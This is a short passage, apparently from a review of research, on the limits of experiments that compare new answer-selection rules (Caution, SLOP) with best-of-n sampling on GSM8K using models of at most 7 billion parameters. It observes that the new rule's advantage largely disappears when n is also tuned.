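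The experiments cover a narrow range. The answering models have at most 7 billion parameters, and GSM8K is the benchmark with the most results. Caution's GSM8K curves come from one answering model, and SLOP's mathematics results come from one benchmark. Most comparisons also test a tuned version of the new rule against best-of-n at the same large n. This shows whether the rule prevents a collapse, but a team that can tune β or θ on labelled answers could use the same labels to choose n. Where Huang and colleagues made the fairer comparison, with n also tuned, the new rule's advantage largely disappeared.
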